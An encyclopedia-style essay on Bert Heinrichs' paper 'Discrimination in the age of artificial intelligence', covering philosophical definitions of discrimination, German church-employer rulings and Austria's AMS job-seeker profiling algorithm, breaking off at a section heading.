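# Bert Heinrichs' paper "Discrimination in the age of artificial intelligence"

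## The paper and the debate it joined

"Discrimination in the age of artificial intelligence" is a paper in moral philosophy by the German philosopher Bert Heinrichs. The twelve-page paper appeared online in the journal *AI & Society* in April 2021 and then in the journal's 2022 volume. Heinrichs asks whether discrimination gets worse when organisations let computers decide, or help to decide, who gets a job interview, a loan or a public benefit. Several prominent critics had argued that it does. Heinrichs thinks this general charge is unfounded, but he endorses a narrower one.

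According to the University of Bonn (*Prof. Dr. Bert Heinrichs*), Heinrichs is professor of ethics and applied ethics at its Institute for Science and Ethics and heads a group on neuroethics and the ethics of AI at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a national research centre. Much of his work on AI concerns medicine, but he wrote about discrimination long before he wrote about algorithms. His 2007 article "What is discrimination and when is it morally wrong?" contains some of the examples he uses again in the 2021 paper.

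Heinrichs first argues that calling an act discrimination reports a moral verdict that people have already reached on other grounds, so the label cannot be the reason why the act is wrong. In his view, critics of AI often use the word as if it were such a reason. He argues that anyone who objects to an automated system has to say which moral concerns count in that setting and how to weigh them against each other. He concedes that where people do agree on what counts as discrimination, a system whose workings they cannot inspect may stop them from noticing it.

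The argument depends mostly on its first step, which belongs to a debate about what discrimination is and why it is wrong, whether or not computers are involved. Philosophers took up this debate surprisingly late. Sangiuliano notes in *Discrimination*, a 2026 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that as late as 2010 Sophia Moreau wrote that few philosophers had addressed the topic.

### Lippert-Rasmussen's definition

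Lawyers had long worked with lists of prohibited grounds for discrimination. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, for instance, forbids discrimination on grounds such as race, colour, sex, language, religion, property, birth "or other status". Such a list doesn't show what its items have in common or when to add one. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen offered a definition meant to help with this in *Private Discrimination* (2006), and gave nearly the same one in another article that year, *The badness of discrimination* (2006). Heinrichs quotes the definition from the latter article, calls it the standard view and alters it to build his own.

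On this definition, one party discriminates against another when three conditions hold together.

The first is different treatment. The discriminator treats one person differently from how he treats, or would treat, another. Hypothetical treatment counts because an employer with only female applicants can still discriminate against women. The version Heinrichs quotes adds that the treatment differs in some particular dimension, such as hiring or pay.

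The second condition is that the treatment disadvantages the person who receives it, or that the discriminator believes it does. Lippert-Rasmussen included the discriminator's belief to cover failed attempts to hold someone back, and actual disadvantage to cover harm the discriminator didn't foresee. People are disadvantaged relative to other people, not to their own earlier situation. A private aid agency that gives most of its money to middle-aged white Protestant men discriminates against everyone else, even though it leaves nobody poorer.

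The third condition is that the two people belong to different socially salient groups, or the discriminator thinks they do, and that this suitably explains the treatment. Lippert-Rasmussen illustrates "suitably" with a hypothetical. Suppose that men always died by seventy while every woman lived at least a thousand years, and that doctors short of resources always saved the patient who had lived, or would live, the fewest years. The doctors would always save a man over a woman. Yet this would not be sex discrimination, because they would attach no importance to anyone's sex and would apply the same rule when choosing between two men.

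A group is socially salient if people's perception of who belongs to it shapes how they deal with each other across a wide range of social contexts. Groups defined by race, sex or religion qualify. An employer who turns away an applicant for having green eyes does so for a silly reason, and may be as bad a character as any bigot. But he has not discriminated under a definition that requires social salience, because green eyes make almost no difference to anything else in the applicant's life. Heinrichs observes that the same refusal should count as discrimination in a society that has treated green-eyed people badly for generations, even though nothing about the employer or the applicant is different.

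The restriction explains, for example, why people don't ordinarily accuse an employer of discriminating against the unqualified: "people unqualified for this job" is not a group that structures social life. Lippert-Rasmussen also accepted a drawback of the restriction, which is that an insurer that charges more to people with unlucky genes does not discriminate against them, since they do not (yet) form a salient group. He preferred to call such practices unjust uses of genetic information.

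### Two distinctions

Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of discrimination is non-moralized, meaning that it identifies a kind of treatment without settling whether a given case is wrong. The employer's treatment of the green-eyed applicant may still be wrong even though it does not count as discrimination. Discrimination can also be permissible. In one of his examples, a prison temporarily separates inmates by race during a race riot. The warders discriminate when they sort inmates by membership of a salient group, but they do nothing wrong.

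A moralized definition of discrimination makes wrongness part of the word's meaning, so "permissible discrimination" is a contradiction. Lippert-Rasmussen knew this usage but set it aside on practical grounds, because many scholars have asked whether all discrimination is unjust, and their question makes no sense if the word already means "unjust treatment". Heinrichs instead adopts a moralized definition. He points out that people often use the word in everyday speech to condemn something, and that laws typically prohibit discrimination outright, not just the bad kind.

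The other distinction is between direct and indirect discrimination. An employer who ignores women's applications for top management jobs discriminates directly, since he thinks of the applicants as women and treats them worse for it. Indirect discrimination works through a rule that does not mention the group. Sangiuliano's example is a company that dismisses everyone under five feet ten. The rule refers only to height, but far more women than men lose their jobs because of it.

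Direct and indirect discrimination can each be deliberate or accidental. A manager with an unconscious bias can discriminate directly without meaning to, and a manager who wants to exclude women can choose a height rule because he knows it will have that effect. Philosophers disagree about whether indirect discrimination is discrimination at all. According to Sangiuliano, Benjamin Eidelson thinks that it isn't, and that laws against it are better understood as a way of reducing inequality between groups. Heinrichs says that the distinction between direct and indirect discrimination matters little for his account of the concept. It matters more when algorithms are involved, because an automated system can sort people by postcode or purchases without anyone having entered their race or sex.

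### Four answers to why it is wrong

If discrimination is sometimes permissible, something must distinguish the wrongful cases from the rest. Even if discrimination is defined as always wrong, we still need to explain why. Heinrichs sets out four proposals for what makes it wrong.

Lippert-Rasmussen's own answer is that discrimination, when it is bad, is bad because it harms people by making them worse off, and that it is worse the worse off they already are. The rejected green-eyed applicant can apply to another employer who doesn't care about eye color, and will probably conclude that the first one was odd, whereas an applicant from a despised minority may be refused by one employer after another. This account fits the worst real cases well but has difficulty with harmless ones. Sangiuliano describes a man who fires a woman because he dislikes women but persuades everyone that her work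 was poor, and so does no damage to the standing of women generally. She promptly finds a better-paid job. Most people will still feel that he wronged her. A defender of the harm view can reply that the man showed a rotten character without doing anything impermissible, but that is hard to accept.

In her 2008 book *When Is Discrimination Wrong?*, Deborah Hellman argued that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, that is, when it treats them as less worthy than others. An employer who fires a woman because of her sex demeans her, given the long history of employers treating women as inferior. Firing her because of the number of syllables in her surname would not demean her, since there is no similar history of mistreatment based on surnames. For Hellman, the discriminator must also have power over the victim. Whether an act demeans someone depends on what it publicly expresses in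 that society, not on what the employer privately thinks or how the woman feels about it.

Heinrichs reports that Lippert-Rasmussen rejected this view, on the ground that a discriminator's false beliefs about people's moral status cannot explain what is bad about discrimination. But the passage Heinrichs cites, from *The badness of discrimination*, appeared two years before Hellman's book, which casts doubt on that account. Sangiuliano presents the argument as a reply to the legal philosopher Larry Alexander, who in 1992 had traced the wrong to a mistaken belief that the victim has lower moral worth. The argument uses a hypothetical case in which animals have the same moral status as humans and two scientists carry out the same painful experiments on them. One scientist believes that animals count for less, while the other knows that they count equally. If false belief were what made the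 treatment disrespectful, the first scientist's conduct should be worse, but if anything the second's is.

This is a good argument against Alexander, but it mostly fails against Hellman, because whether an act is demeaning in Hellman's sense does not depend on what the discriminator believes. A more direct objection, which Sangiuliano also discusses, is that public meaning may not matter morally in itself. If a tourist who does not know the language repeats a slur, harming nobody and intending nothing by it, it is hard to say what wrong the tourist has done. If the slur becomes wrong only when it hurts someone or when the speaker ought to have known better, then harm or a bad attitude explains the wrong, rather than public meaning.

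The third proposal comes from Moreau, whose 2010 article "What is discrimination?" argued that discrimination is wrong because it deprives people of deliberative freedom, which is the freedom to make choices about one's life without always having to treat a trait such as one's race as a disadvantage. Moreau (2018), in *Discrimination and Freedom*, gives the example of a Black Canadian who is late for a job interview because the bus was late. The employer will assume the applicant is lazy, and the applicant has to plan around that assumption, at this interview and everywhere else. Another of Moreau's examples is awkward for Hellman. A grocery shop sends all its female recruits to the tills and all its male recruits to the stockroom. Neither job ranks above the other, so the policy does not seem to demean either sex, but it clearly restricts what both can do.

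Moreau says that not every loss of freedom is unfair. Whether a blind passenger with a guide dog is entitled to a ride in a particular taxi depends partly on the driver, whose religion might require him to clean every animal hair from the car. Someone has to weigh the passenger's freedom against the driver's. Heinrichs makes this kind of weighing part of the definition of discrimination.

Finally, Shlomi Segall argued in 2012 that discrimination is bad because it undermines equality of opportunity. If a firm discards the applications of qualified candidates from one ethnic group, those candidates have a smaller chance at the job than equally able rivals. On this view, that inequality is what makes the discrimination bad, whether or not the firm meant any insult.

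### Where the debate stands now

Philosophers have not settled on one of the four. By 2018 Moreau had moved towards a pluralist view, on which freedom is only part of the explanation, and has since argued that discrimination can wrong people in several independent ways: by keeping a group in a subordinate position, by violating deliberative freedom, and by denying people goods they need to take part in society as equals. Sangiuliano describes growing interest in the first of these, social subordination, but points out that it raises the old question again, whether subordination is objectionable because it harms people or because it disrespects them.

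If anything, philosophers now agree less on how to define discrimination. In the previous Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Andrew Altman treated social salience as essential to any workable account. Sangiuliano starts from a less specific definition, disadvantage because of a trait, and treats salience as one contested way to specify it further. Some philosophers allow any trait, even having been born in a hospital painted pink. Others restrict discrimination to groups that society has disadvantaged, which would make it impossible to discriminate against a dominant group.

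The current entry leans against the moralized kind of definition that Heinrichs chose. Sangiuliano uses a morally neutral definition and explains the word's accusing tone by saying that calling something discrimination raises a suspicion of wrongdoing without proving it. He also cites Eidelson's warning that people who build moral judgements into a definition may bring in assumptions that nobody then examines. Heinrichs makes a similar complaint about how critics of AI use the word, but he draws the opposite lesson about how to define it.

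### The charge against automated decisions

The critics Heinrichs has in mind wrote mainly in the second half of the 2010s. Virginia Eubanks makes the charge most bluntly in *Automating Inequality* (2017), arguing that automated decision-making "intensifies discrimination". Eubanks writes that forty years earlier people made nearly all the major decisions about employment, credit and public services, sometimes using actuarial tables, but machines now make many of them. People trust the results because computers seem objective, but programmers introduce bias through the way they write the system, the data they select and the measures of success they choose. Heinrichs reads Eubanks as claiming that such systems are much worse than human officials, not just that they are no better.

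In *The Black Box Society* (2015), Frank Pasquale gives a more conditional warning that digital discrimination will intensify unless society as a whole commits itself to fair data practices. Pasquale's main subject is the secrecy of the algorithms through which companies control money and information. By 2018, similar worries had reached official bodies. In a report for the Council of Europe that year, Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius called some new kinds of AI-driven differentiation unfair and added that "some might say" they were discriminatory.

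Eubanks wrote about systems that check eligibility for benefits, rank applicants or predict risk. These systems help determine which neighbourhoods the police patrol, which families get help and whom the authorities investigate for fraud. Some learn patterns from large datasets, while others are fairly simple scoring formulas that a clerk could in principle work through by hand. Heinrichs follows the critics in using "AI" loosely for all of them, and writes "AI/ADM" for artificial intelligence and automated decision-making together. He separates the simple models from the complex ones only near the end of the paper.

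The claim that these systems aggravate discrimination implies a comparison, presumably with the officials and managers who made the decisions before. Eubanks records that administrators and engineers in Indiana, Los Angeles and Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, maintained that their tools reduced discrimination. Heinrichs argues that people need to agree on what makes something a case of discrimination before they can try to settle this disagreement by counting cases under both arrangements.

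## How Heinrichs defines discrimination and explains its wrongness

Heinrichs adapts Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of discrimination by deleting the words "socially salient" and adding a condition about ethics. He draws on the philosopher Frej Thomsen for the deletion, who argued in 2013 that a definition of discrimination should not restrict it to certain groups.

### Why he drops social salience

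Thomsen considered two ways to identify the groups that matter. One is to look for something special about the traits themselves, such as that people cannot change them. This criterion covers race and national origin but leaves out language, religion, political opinion and property, which are all on the International Covenant's list of forbidden grounds. It also covers shoe size, which nobody thinks belongs in a treaty. Heinrichs reports that the same problem arises if the criterion is whether people are responsible for acquiring or keeping a trait.

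The other way is to look at the surrounding society, as Lippert-Rasmussen did. Thomsen objects that this excludes eccentric cases. Sangiuliano cites Thomsen's example of people whose first names have fewer than two syllables. If discrimination requires salience, an employer who refuses to hire anyone called John or Ann does not discriminate. Heinrichs doesn't press this objection, because Lippert-Rasmussen had already accepted that such cases don't count as discrimination.

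Heinrichs' own objection is that a definition based on salience covers too many cases. Suppose a bikini manufacturer wants models for a new collection and turns away the men who apply. Sex is a highly salient trait, but hardly anyone would call this discrimination. The link between the job and being a woman might explain why, and EU employment law has roughly this kind of exception for genuine occupational requirements. (The directive Heinrichs quotes, 2000/78, doesn't cover sex, which falls under a separate directive with a similar exception.) But Heinrichs denies that such a link is ever purely factual. A disabled employee may be unable to do a job unless the employer pays for costly changes to the workplace, and we may still expect the employer to pay, even though the disability is linked to the job. To decide which links excuse an employer, we have to judge what we can reasonably ask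 of the employer.

That seems right, but the swimwear case weakens Lippert-Rasmussen's account less than Heinrichs suggests. Lippert-Rasmussen can answer that the manufacturer discriminates but does nothing wrong, like the prison warders who separate inmates during a race riot. The case counts against him only if discrimination is wrong by definition, as Heinrichs goes on to propose. Eidelson's warning about unexamined moral assumptions applies here too, but Heinrichs can reasonably reply that he states the moral views as a separate condition in his definition, where anyone can examine them.

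Heinrichs concludes that salience is neither necessary nor sufficient for discrimination, but he offers little support for the claim that it isn't necessary. His green-eyed applicant becomes a victim of discrimination in a society with a history of mistreating green-eyed people. Green eyes are salient in that society, so Lippert-Rasmussen would also count this as discrimination. Heinrichs needs a case of discrimination without salience, like the one-syllable names, but he chose not to rely on those.

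### The four conditions

On the revised definition, X discriminates against Y in some dimension, such as hiring, if and only if:

1. X treats Y differently from how X treats, or would treat, Z.
2. The treatment disadvantages Y, or X believes that it does.
3. Y and Z belong to different groups, or X believes that they do, and this suitably explains the treatment.
4. The treatment does not accord with an established weighting, ω, of the relevant ethical concerns.

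Heinrichs thus keeps the groups that Thomsen objected to and drops only the requirement that they be salient. It is unclear how much this separates their views in practice. Without salience, any shared trait seems enough to make a group, including a short name or a large shoe size, so distinguishing discrimination from ordinary selection depends almost entirely on the fourth condition.

The relevant ethical concerns are mostly prima facie principles, meaning principles that count for or against an act but can be outweighed by others. Heinrichs mentions respect for people's self-determination, doing no harm, and justice. He also includes features of the particular setting and more concrete ideas of fairness, which may reflect how people have treated a group in the past. People arrive at ω by weighing these concerns against each other and deciding which should prevail in that setting. This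 is not a calculation, and Heinrichs gives no procedure for it.

His main illustration is a business owner who rejects an applicant because of a feature irrelevant to the job. Suppose a woman applies for an accounting job, and the owner would have hired a man with the same record. He treats her differently, and the treatment disadvantages her because she doesn't get the job. Her group explains the treatment, since he rejects her because she is a woman. Whether the case meets the fourth condition depends on two competing claims. The owner can say that it's his firm and he may hire whomever he likes, which Heinrichs accepts as a real moral claim. The applicant can say that the owner should consider only her qualifications. In societies like Heinrichs' own, people have weighed these claims and decided that hers is stronger. The rejection goes against that settled view, so it is discrimination.

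If the applicant can't do accounts, the first three conditions still hold, since the unqualified are a group too. But nobody holds the settled view that the owner must hire her, so the fourth condition fails. The same is true of the men who want to model bikinis. Heinrichs' definition differs from Lippert-Rasmussen's on the green-eyed applicant. Eye color is irrelevant to most jobs, so under Heinrichs' definition an employer who rejects him for it probably discriminates, even where green-eyed people have no history of mistreatment. Heinrichs doesn't draw this conclusion, but his definition seems to imply it.

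### A verdict that people have already reached

Heinrichs thinks the correct way to use the word "discrimination" is "Action A is a case of discrimination, because of ω". He rejects the more familiar "Action A is wrong, because it is a case of discrimination". On his definition, people must know that the owner went against the settled balance before they can know that he discriminated against the accountant, and by then they already know that he acted wrongly and why. Calling it discrimination gives them no further reason to think it wrong. If people haven't settled on a balance, anyone who uses the word assumes what they need to argue for.

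"Murder" works similarly if it means wrongful killing. Someone who says that a killing was wrong because it was murder hasn't told us what made it wrong, but we do learn that the speaker rules out self-defence and other excuses. People who say "wrong because discriminatory" may likewise be using shorthand for a balance that everyone in the conversation accepts. Heinrichs allows that where a balance exists, people can rightly use the word to indicate it.

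He also uses the definition to explain why non-discrimination can look like an unusually powerful moral principle. Keeping promises is a prima facie principle, and most people would break a promise to save a life. We seldom hear anyone say that they discriminated against someone but that other considerations justified it. In Heinrichs' view this is because "discrimination" expresses an all-things-considered judgement, which people reach only after weighing the other considerations. Nothing remains to outweigh it. So non-discrimination is not a prima facie principle at all. (Heinrichs muddies this at one point by describing an act as "pro tanto" discrimination, a term philosophers use for considerations that others *can* outweigh.)

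He concludes that discrimination has no single wrong-making feature. What makes a case wrong depends on which principle outweighs the others, so it may be harm in one setting and a denied right or a lost opportunity in another. He therefore expects that the dispute between Lippert-Rasmussen, Hellman, Moreau and Segall will never be settled in favour of one of them. Sangiuliano treats it as an open question whether discrimination has one wrong-making feature or many, and whether it needs a special explanation beyond general moral theory. One can hold that there are many such features without accepting ω, as Moreau now does.

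### The test case: church employers

Heinrichs tests the account on religious employers. In Germany, the churches employ hundreds of thousands of people (Rhein-Zeitung, *Bundesarbeitsgericht*, 2026). For a long time they could require staff to share their faith, although religion appears on almost every list of prohibited grounds.

Siebold's *Holy Orders or Higher Law* (2025) describes the case of Vera Egenberger, who applied in 2012 for a job on an anti-racism project at an organisation belonging to the Diakonie, the Protestant church's welfare arm. The job required church membership, which she didn't have. The employer never invited her to an interview, and she sued for compensation. In April 2018 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a church may require membership only if the nature of the job, or the circumstances in which it is done, make membership objectively necessary given the church's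 ethos. The requirement must also be proportionate, and independent courts must be able to review it. That October the Federal Labour Court, Germany's highest court for employment cases, found no such necessity and ruled for Egenberger.

Heinrichs discusses this alongside the case of a chief physician whom a Catholic hospital dismissed for remarrying. The Federal Constitutional Court sided with the hospital in 2014. The Labour Court then referred the case to the EU Court, which ruled against the hospital in September 2018. As Anna Giehl recounts, the Labour Court decided the case in 2019 by the EU Court's standards, which differed from those the Constitutional Court had set.

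Heinrichs infers that the EU judges had authorised a new weighting, under which a practice that had not counted as discrimination now did. He adds that the Constitutional Court's ruling shows that the new weighting was "not (yet) generally accepted". But the Constitutional Court ruled in 2014, four years before the EU rulings, so its decision cannot show how anyone received them. The Diakonie's constitutional complaint over the Egenberger judgment, still pending when his paper appeared, would have been better evidence.

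The Constitutional Court decided that complaint on 29 September 2025. In Verfassungsblog's *Egenberger* (2025), Mattias Wendel and Sarah Geiger explain that the Diakonie had asked the judges to disregard the EU ruling, arguing that the EU Court had exceeded its powers. The judges refused, but they held that the Labour Court had misjudged how much leeway EU law leaves to member states and had therefore given too little weight to the church's right of self-determination. They quashed its judgment, as the law journal EuGRZ (2025) reports, and the Labour Court has to decide the case again.

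The Constitutional Court also changed its own test. Previously, judges asked only whether a church's account of what its faith required was plausible, and then balanced the interests on both sides. According to Wendel and Geiger, they must now also establish whether there is objectively a direct link between church membership and the particular job. According to a research note for the German parliament, Deutscher Bundestag's *Der Egenberger-Beschluss des BVerfG vom 29. September 2025* (2025), the more a post matters to the community's religious identity, the more weight the membership requirement carries against protection from discrimination.

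The EU Court returned to the subject in March 2026, in the case of a Catholic pregnancy counsellor whose employer dismissed her for leaving the church. Geiger and Johanna Kramer, in Verfassungsblog's *Selectivity of Religious Ethos on Trial* (2026), report that she left over an extra church levy on members married to a high earner of another faith. The judges held that because her employer had non-Catholics doing the same job, it could not treat membership as essential and dismiss her solely for leaving. In November the Labour Court ruled the dismissal invalid, according to Schebitz's *Kirchenaustritt* (2026).

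So Heinrichs was right that the weighting was unsettled when he wrote, though he cited the wrong evidence for it. Since then the courts have moved towards a common method, and Geiger and Kramer think their approaches are converging. The Catholic church has also changed its own rules. Stefan Sell (2026) notes in *Erneut könnte es einen arbeitsrechtlichen Grundsatzfall für kirchliche Arbeitgeber geben* that a reform agreed in late 2022 placed employees' relationships outside the employer's authority, which would presumably have protected the remarried physician.

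Commentators disagree about whether the Constitutional Court's 2025 decision struck the right balance between church autonomy and non-discrimination. Verfassungsblog's *Religiously Sensitive Union Law in Fundamental-Rights Pluralism* (2026) praises the decision as prudent and balanced, while Verfassungsblog's *Zwei Schritte vor, zwei zurück* (2025) calls the court's balancing a step backwards. Heinrichs' account leaves it somewhat indeterminate whether the Diakonie discriminated against Egenberger.

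The rulings also raise a difficulty that Heinrichs doesn't discuss. The judges weigh protection against discrimination against church autonomy, so they treat non-discrimination as one consideration among several. Heinrichs holds that this is impossible, because an act counts as discrimination only once the weighing is done. He could reply that the judges are really weighing an applicant's claim not to lose a job over her religion, and that they decide about discrimination at the end. The wording of the EU exception for occupational requirements supports this reply, since a difference in treatment that meets it "shall not constitute discrimination". He also says in a footnote that the legal concept may differ from the ethical one. But he can't rely on that footnote too much, because he cites the fact that laws prohibit discrimination outright as support for his moralized definition.

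### Accepted or justified?

The most serious problem with Heinrichs' definition is that the word "established" is ambiguous. It could mean that people in a society accept the weighting, or that the weighting is the right one. Heinrichs doesn't address this objection.

Suppose it means accepted. Imagine a society in which nearly everyone, including the judges, agrees that an employer's freedom to choose outweighs a Black applicant's claim to fair consideration. An employer who hires only white people then acts in accordance with ω, so the fourth condition fails and he does not discriminate. Now suppose another employer in the same society thinks this is disgraceful and reserves a single post for a Black applicant. She treats white applicants differently, to their disadvantage, because of their group, and contrary to ω. All four conditions hold, so she discriminates. Since Heinrichs says that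 discrimination is always wrong, she also acts wrongly, while the definition gives no grounds for objecting to the employer who hires only white people.

This reading also raises a problem about reformers such as Egenberger. When she first complained of discrimination, the accepted weighting in Germany arguably favoured the churches. If so, on this reading her complaint was false when she made it and became true only because the EU Court agreed with her.

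If "established" means justified, these results no longer follow. The racist weighting is a mistake, however many people share it, and the employer who hires only white people discriminates. But then we need a theory of what makes a weighting correct, and the paper has none. It lists concerns without showing how to rank them. Heinrichs also holds that where people disagree about the weighting, the question of discrimination is open, and he relies on this when he discusses AI. If there is a correct weighting, however, one side may already be right, so disagreement alone doesn't leave the question open.

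Heinrichs' wording mostly favours the "accepted" reading. He refers to a social consensus and to agreements people have reached, and he denies that any globally applicable standard determines the right weighting. Yet he also describes discrimination as an "inappropriate balancing" of ethical concerns that wrongs someone, which suggests the other reading.

His best reply is probably somewhere in between. He describes ω as the result of moral deliberation, and a society that never took Black people's claims seriously has left some of the relevant concerns out of its deliberation. On this view, a weighting is established only if people reached it by a process that counted everyone's claims. This deals with crude racism, but a society might hear everyone out and still get the answer wrong. Heinrichs would also need some moral theory to say whose claims count and how much.

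He could instead accept the uncomfortable result that the employer in the racist society does not discriminate. We would lose only the word, since on Heinrichs' view we could still condemn the employer for harming people and denying them opportunities. That is consistent, but it fits poorly with his appeal to everyday language, because hardly anyone would agree that a society stops discriminating once enough people approve of it.

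### Racist violence

Heinrichs says that brutally beating someone because of their group is battery, and that we would hardly call it discrimination. He thinks a discriminator must have some prima facie moral reason that counts in favor of the act, such as the employer's right to choose staff. The attacker has no such reason.

Heinrichs' own four conditions imply that the beating is discrimination. The attacker treats the victim differently from other people, to the victim's disadvantage, because of the victim's group, and no established weighting permits it. To avoid this result, Heinrichs would need a fifth condition requiring some reason in favour of the act. He writes as if the fourth condition already implied this, but an act can go against a weighting even when nothing counts in its favour.

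The best argument for the exclusion is that discrimination is the misuse of a discretion that someone legitimately has. Employers may choose whom to hire and landlords may choose tenants, and they go wrong by choosing on certain grounds. Nobody may choose whom to beat up, and it would be grotesque to tell a racist attacker that he should have attacked people of all races equally. This argument has some force, and it explains why "discrimination" can sound too mild for a racist assault. But the word can still apply. The attacker picked his victim because of race, and most people would count that as a wrong on top of the injury. The argument also implies, oddly, that a police officer who beats only Black suspects might discriminate, because officers have some authority to use force, while a civilian who does the same thing doesn't.

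### Reinhardt's alternative

Karoline Reinhardt (2024), in *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?*, starts from the opposite kind of definition. Reinhardt uses "discriminate" in its old sense of drawing distinctions, so every algorithm must discriminate to work. A program that finds cars in photographs discriminates between cars and everything else, and German law discriminates when it bars anyone under forty from becoming president. Reinhardt then has to explain which distinctions are wrong, and adopts Hellman's answer that they are the demeaning ones.

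Hellman's example comes from Nelson Mandela's autobiography. Under apartheid, prisons made Black inmates wear shorts while white and Asian inmates wore long trousers. Shorts suited the climate, but they marked grown men as boys. Heinrichs would have trouble with this case because his second condition fails if the shorts were no disadvantage, and his fourth may fail if "established" means accepted by those in charge. He could reply, plausibly, that humiliation is itself a disadvantage. He could also reply that a regime that ignored most of the population had not established anything.

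Reinhardt answers more directly that what counts as demeaning varies with the social context, but the reason demeaning people is wrong does not. Reinhardt takes that reason from Immanuel Kant, who held that we owe every person respect. This duty requires us to refrain from acts that deny someone's dignity, whatever we feel towards them. An act can be demeaning even if the victim does not notice and nobody intends it, which matters when a computer draws the distinction. The duty of respect provides the fixed moral standard that Heinrichs lacks, so a society cannot make a demeaning practice acceptable by agreeing on it.

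Heinrichs could accept all of this and count respect as one of the concerns that go into ω, but he would object to making it the only one. Reinhardt notes that on a common reading Kant's duty allows no exceptions. Such a duty is hard to apply when both sides have a serious claim. It isn't obvious that the Diakonie demeaned Vera Egenberger by wanting a Protestant for the job, but it may still have treated her unfairly. The German and EU judges argued about how closely the work was connected to the faith and how much freedom a church should have in choosing its staff. Heinrichs' account at least directs attention to those questions, though it leaves the judges to answer them.

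## Whether AI makes discrimination worse

Heinrichs sorts the uses of AI/ADM into three groups by how far people have agreed on a weighting of the ethical concerns (ω). In the first, they have no settled weighting. In the second, they have one but dispute how it applies. In the third, the weighting is settled, and people can usually recognise discrimination. The third group is the only one in which he accepts that AI can make discrimination worse.

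Suppose a car insurer charges more to people who shop late at night, and nobody has yet worked out whether insurers may do this. On Heinrichs' account, it is too early to call the practice discrimination, whether a clerk or a program sets the price, so it is also too early to say the program makes discrimination worse. At most, he thinks, the program may start an overdue debate.

This follows from his definition, but it does little to defend the insurer. Nurses on late shifts might pay more for reasons unrelated to how they drive, and a critic can object to that without using the word "discrimination". Eubanks could likewise restate most of her charge as a claim about harm to poor people, and Heinrichs' argument wouldn't apply to it.

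Heinrichs also suggests that if AI indisputably made discrimination worse, we would have to conclude that the people who introduce it are morally corrupt. This argument is weak, because organisations buy these systems to save time and money, and many may never have checked whether the systems make discrimination worse.

### The Austrian job-centre algorithm

Heinrichs' example of a disputed weighting is a statistical model developed by AMS, Austria's public employment service, to estimate job seekers' chances of finding work. Allhutter and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, describe how AMS planned to sort people into three groups:

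- Group A had a better than 66% chance of at least three months' work within the next seven months.
- Group C had a less than 25% chance of at least six months' work within the next two years.
- Group B was everyone else.

AMS meant to spend most of its money on group B, because in its experience expensive programmes did little for the other two.

The model is a logistic regression. Each characteristic adds or subtracts a fixed weight, and a formula turns the total into a probability. In the illustrative version that AMS's contractor Synthesis published, the weight for being a woman was −0.14 and the weight for a health impairment was −0.67. If a healthy man's weights add up to zero, his estimated chance is 50%. A woman with the same record gets about 46.5%, and a man with an impairment about 34%. Caring for children or relatives lowered the estimate only for women.

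Kayser-Bril (2019), in *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem*, judged the system "very likely illegal" under anti-discrimination law. The agency, AMS, replied that the weights reflected the "harsh reality" of the labour market, and that care duties had made little difference to men's prospects. Its head, Johannes Kopf, also denied that the decisions were purely automated, according to Digital Watch's *Discriminatory employment algorithm towards women and disabled*. Heinrichs reads AMS as also making the moral argument that wasting public money on programmes for people who won't benefit is unfair to those who would.

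Allhutter and colleagues worry about a feedback loop in which people with low scores get less support and stay unemployed for longer, which lowers the scores of similar people when AMS updates the model. They also object that the model treats women as a homogeneous group, although employers in some sectors prefer women.

That second complaint resembles a more general objection to judging individuals by group averages. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, points out that this objection would rule out every model of this kind, because two people with the same inputs always get the same output. Binns also reports Frederick Schauer's reply that even an aptitude test generalises, from test scores to performance at work. So the better reading of the complaint is probably that "woman" is too crude a predictor.

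The "harsh reality" defence has a different weakness, which is that it defends the prediction but not what AMS does with it. An agency that learns women have worse prospects could give them more help. The negative weight would sometimes have had this effect. A man with an estimated 67% chance goes into group A and gets little support, while a woman with the same record scores about 64% and goes into group B, which gets the most. Near the boundary between B and C, a similar penalty would move her into group C, where she would get less support, though how much less is unclear. Allhutter and colleagues describe AMS's plan to hand group C over to an external institution, whereas PPC Land, reporting on a later court ruling, says 90–95% of support measures were still open to the group, with expensive specialised training excluded.

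Kern and colleagues, in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, tested the published weights on records of job seekers under 25 in Vienna. The model misclassified more than 30% of them. It also tended to place women in the high-chances group by mistake, so some young women who needed support would have missed it because their scores were too high. The results don't cover older women, and the researchers compared the model with other statistical models rather than with AMS advisers, so the results don't show whether it would have made discrimination worse.

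Heinrichs thinks the two sides disagree partly about whether past injustice and present disadvantage should count in the weighting, and by how much. He says the question of discrimination is open until they agree. But he also concludes that using AI does not aggravate discrimination in such cases. If the question is open, the critics may turn out to be right, and a national rollout would then have repeated the same wrong in thousands of cases. Heinrichs can therefore conclude only that nobody has yet shown that AI aggravates discrimination in such cases.

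The courts never settled it either. In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned the system from January 2021 unless AMS could show a proper legal basis for it. The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban that December. In 2023 the country's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, reversed that decision (*Ro 2021/04/0010-11*). It relied on an EU ruling about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, under which a score can itself be an automated decision if it largely determines what someone else then decides. The court sent the case back so that the lower court could establish how much the score influenced AMS advisers.

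On 1 September 2025 the lower court again ruled for AMS, because advisers could override the score, as Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports. But AMS had already deleted everything connected with the system in autumn 2020, and Kopf said it would not revive the project, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. The judges were applying data protection law, so they didn't decide whether the weights for women and disabled people were discriminatory.

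### Epistemic opacity

Even where people have a settled weighting, Heinrichs thinks they often can't check a program against it as easily as they could check a clerk, because of what the philosopher Paul Humphreys called epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to people if they do not or cannot know elements that matter to its result. Some systems are only contingently opaque, for instance because a company keeps its formula secret. Others are essentially opaque. Even someone with full access to a large neural network, for example, may be unable to follow how thousands of interacting features produced a particular answer.

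To judge whether a hiring program violates a rule about women that everyone accepts, people need to know which features it uses, where the data came from and how they affected the result. Without this information, the rule may go unenforced. Heinrichs describes three ways this can happen.

#### Undisclosed inputs

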